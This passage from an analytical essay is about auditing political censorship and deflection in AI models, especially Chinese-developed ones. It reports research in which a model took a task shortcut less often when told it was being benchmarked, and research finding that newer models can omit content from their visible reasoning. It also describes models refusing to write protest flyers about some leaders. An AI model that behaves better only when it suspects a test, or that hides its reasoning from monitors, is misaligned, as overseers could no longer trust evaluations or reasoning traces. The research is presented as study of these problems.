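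Other evidence suggests that suspicion can change behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. The model took a shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

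Anthropic's own audit supports this, but not conclusively. The blogger cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that in 43% of the audit's transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those for Opus 5.5, the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. But Anthropic published almost nothing about whether the awareness made the models behave better or worse, or by how much.

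For political questions, the effect could go in either direction. A model that had learned to be frank and even-handed in evaluations might answer an auditor more fully than it answers the public, so the audit would underestimate deflection. A Chinese-developed model might instead become more guarded when a question looks like part of a test, because its developer has to prepare it for the refusal test in the Chinese standard. Both are guesses until someone measures the effect.

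An auditor could measure how much the appearance of a test changes a model's answers by borrowing peralice's method and asking every question with and without a line that identifies it as a test. If the model already responds to nearly every question as if it were a test, the extra line will change little, and the lack of a difference will be falsely reassuring. A better audit would add a third version that resembles ordinary use, such as a pupil asking for help with homework about the protest. If the model reveals more in response to the bare questions than to the pupil, the audit has overstated how much it reveals in ordinary use.

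Matching questions only partly removes the effect of a model treating them as a test. If the model does so equally often on both sides of a pair, the effect may cancel out of the gap between them. But a question about a banned protest is more likely to look like a test than one about a book fair, so the effect probably won't cancel out completely. Sending each request in a fresh conversation, as Liu and colleagues did, also helps, because it gives a model less evidence of a test than a single conversation containing 145 questions about Chinese politics.

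The AISI research also weakens the comparison between a model's written reasoning and its answer. According to 凤凰网科技, newer models were better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when AISI told them to. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could also solve, without writing down any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the previous limit was about six minutes. A model that can do this could also decide to leave an arrest out of its answer without writing down that decision. AISI did not measure how often models hide their reasoning in normal use, and it still considers monitoring useful. But when a 2026 model's reasoning omits a fact, that is weaker evidence that the model doesn't know the fact than it was for DeepSeek-R1.

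### Restrictions that travel with a model

Weibo's censors control only what people can read on Weibo, and a company that copied Weibo's software would not get its censors. But anyone who copies a model's weights also copies the restrictions in them. Qiu and colleagues warn that companies can build such restrictions into their products and pass them on to users without anyone noticing.

Many companies now build on Chinese models. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an article by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, cites an estimate that Alibaba's Qwen models were the starting point for 1% of new adaptations of open models in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026. In one well-known case, the coding company Cursor based its Composer 2 on another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi 2.5, and critics objected when this became known in March 2026. A coding assistant may never be asked about Tiananmen Square,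 but a tutoring or news product built the same way would be.

Whether a model's restrictions carry over to a copy depends on what someone copies. In the simplest case, a person downloads the weights and runs them unchanged. Frank did this with Qwen3-8B and classed 74% of its answers to a set of adversarial prompts as censored in favour of the Chinese Communist Party. No provider's filter was involved, so the restrictions must have been in the weights.

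The same model can behave differently on another company's computers. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of several models on 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China. Researchers measured how far each model's answers departed from those of a mostly Western comparison group. DeepSeek-R1's answers departed further than the others in all ten categories of question, but those from a copy hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. The two copies were almost indistinguishable on political questions about the United States. DeepSeek's filters could explain the difference, or Amazon could have added or changed something. Either way, an auditor who tested only one copy would have been wrong about the other.

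Copying can also be less direct. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on an existing model's answers without copying its weights. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites a 2025 study by Naseh and colleagues, who found that DeepSeek-R1's restrictions passed to models distilled from it.

A more recent experiment found the opposite. The San Francisco company CTGT distilled a model from DeepSeek V4 Flash, a demanding choice of teacher. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models and found that V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests involving harmless political claims but only 18% involving claims critical of China, the largest gap of any model tested. Ten of the models had gaps of under 10 points.

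*Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a test in which CTGT gave 152 pairs of matched prompts to a DeepSeek teacher model and its student. When asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, the teacher answered that there was no evidence they existed. The student answered that evidence showed China had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". Judge models from four US companies assessed the answers, and CTGT concluded that the student had not inherited the censorship.

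The two findings need not conflict. CTGT built its model with financial work in mind, so the teacher's text may have contained little about politics. Some of DeepSeek's own distilled models also started from Qwen, which could have added its own restrictions. CTGT tested only one pair of models and does not know why the censorship did not carry over. It also sells customised models to companies that worry about this problem, although it says the models it ships to customers don't use Chinese ones. The experiment shows that a student model does not always inherit its teacher's restrictions, but a buyer cannot assume that any particular student is free of them.

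Developers can also change the weights. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reports that some groups have retrained DeepSeek-R1 on factual answers to questions it used to suppress, while others have found and removed the parameters most closely associated with censorship. Both approaches reportedly reduced refusals and left the model's other abilities largely intact. The paper concludes that the censorship isn't permanent but can't be removed cleanly. However, Frank's comparison of Qwen models showed that a fall in refusals is weak evidence that censorship has gone. A developer who advertises an "uncensored" copy should therefore also publish its rates of deflection and omission.

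Restrictions spread when a model is copied, which makes auditing harder. There are far more copies than anyone can test, and a company may not say which model its product uses. But auditing is also easier when the weights are public, because an auditor can look inside the model, remove the filters and repeat another auditor's test exactly, none of which was possible with Weibo.

### What carries over from human censorship

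Liu and colleagues distinguish between the targets of censorship, the kinds of political activity it restricts, and its enforcement, or how broadly, in what form and how firmly it restricts them. They conclude that Chinese-developed models have the same targets as the human censors, reacting to Chinese politics and to collective-action potential. But the enforcement differs, since the models also refuse some mere criticism, deflect more in Chinese, and often answer when someone rewords the request.

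They attribute the change to the different incentives of governments and companies. Complaints give rulers useful information, but a developer gets none of it and has reason to be cautious. The result may even be bad for the government, because a citizen who asks a chatbot for help with a complaint about a local official and receives a paragraph about the rule of law may never send the complaint.

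The main difficulty for this account is that US-developed models also react to China and to organising, though less strongly. Some of what looks like an inherited target may be caution about political organising, which developers anywhere could teach a model. Liu and colleagues accept this and base their case on the size of the two effects and their combination. They also note that their claim about restrictions travelling abroad is conditional, because they could not separate the effects of the weights from those of the filters.

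### Whether to call it censorship

Pan and Xu define censorship as "government-mandated content restrictions implemented by companies under regulatory compulsion". By that definition, an auditor who finds a missing answer also has to show that a government ordered the restriction before calling it censorship.

The general orders for services offered in China are public and, according to CEIAS, include a duty to keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords. These orders make "censorship" a reasonable word for the overall pattern, though they don't prove that the government caused any particular deflection.

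No comparable order is known for US models, but some researchers use the word "censorship" for them too, as Yadav and colleagues did for Meta's Llama 3.1. The Oversight Board's *An Export We Don’t Want* uses "censorship-by-proxy" instead, and argues that the effect on users is what matters, whether or not anyone intended it.

The Board's results show why it finds the term apt. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and wrote all five about Donald Trump. Llama 4 Maverick also refused all five about Xi, once on the grounds that criticising leaders could be "sensitive or illegal" in China. Gemini 3 Pro often cited laws against insulting the monarchy when it refused flyers about the kings of Thailand and Cambodia. The Board sent these requests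 from Australia, where no such laws apply. If a model really refuses because of a foreign law, that law is restricting speech in a country whose voters had no say in it.

But the Board could not determine why the models refused (Fortune, 2026). The legal scholar Nicolas Suzor, who wrote about the study for the Board, lists several possible causes other than deliberate censorship, including biased training data, safety measures that interact badly and inadequate checks by developers (summarized in the Digital Constitutionalism Network's *DCN Member Nicolas Suzor on How AI May Be Globalising Restrictions*). The models also differed greatly in how often they refused. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the requests, which would be surprising if pressure from foreign governments were affecting the whole industry.

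"Censorship" is the wrong word for an auditor's report when nobody can show a state order. Using it implies a motive that an auditor cannot determine from the answers, and it adds nothing to the finding that a model refused five requests for flyers about one leader and none about another. "Refusal", "deflection" and "omission" describe what the user received and are accurate whatever the cause.

The narrow definition of censorship can miss a state's influence when there was no order. Waight and colleagues found that Claude Opus's answers about China's leaders and institutions were more favourable in Chinese than in English 88.2% of the time. Chinese state media probably contributed to that, although no official needed to contact Anthropic. "State influence" describes such a case better than "censorship". Because orders can be secret, an auditor who has found no order should report that none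 was found, not that the developer acted freely.
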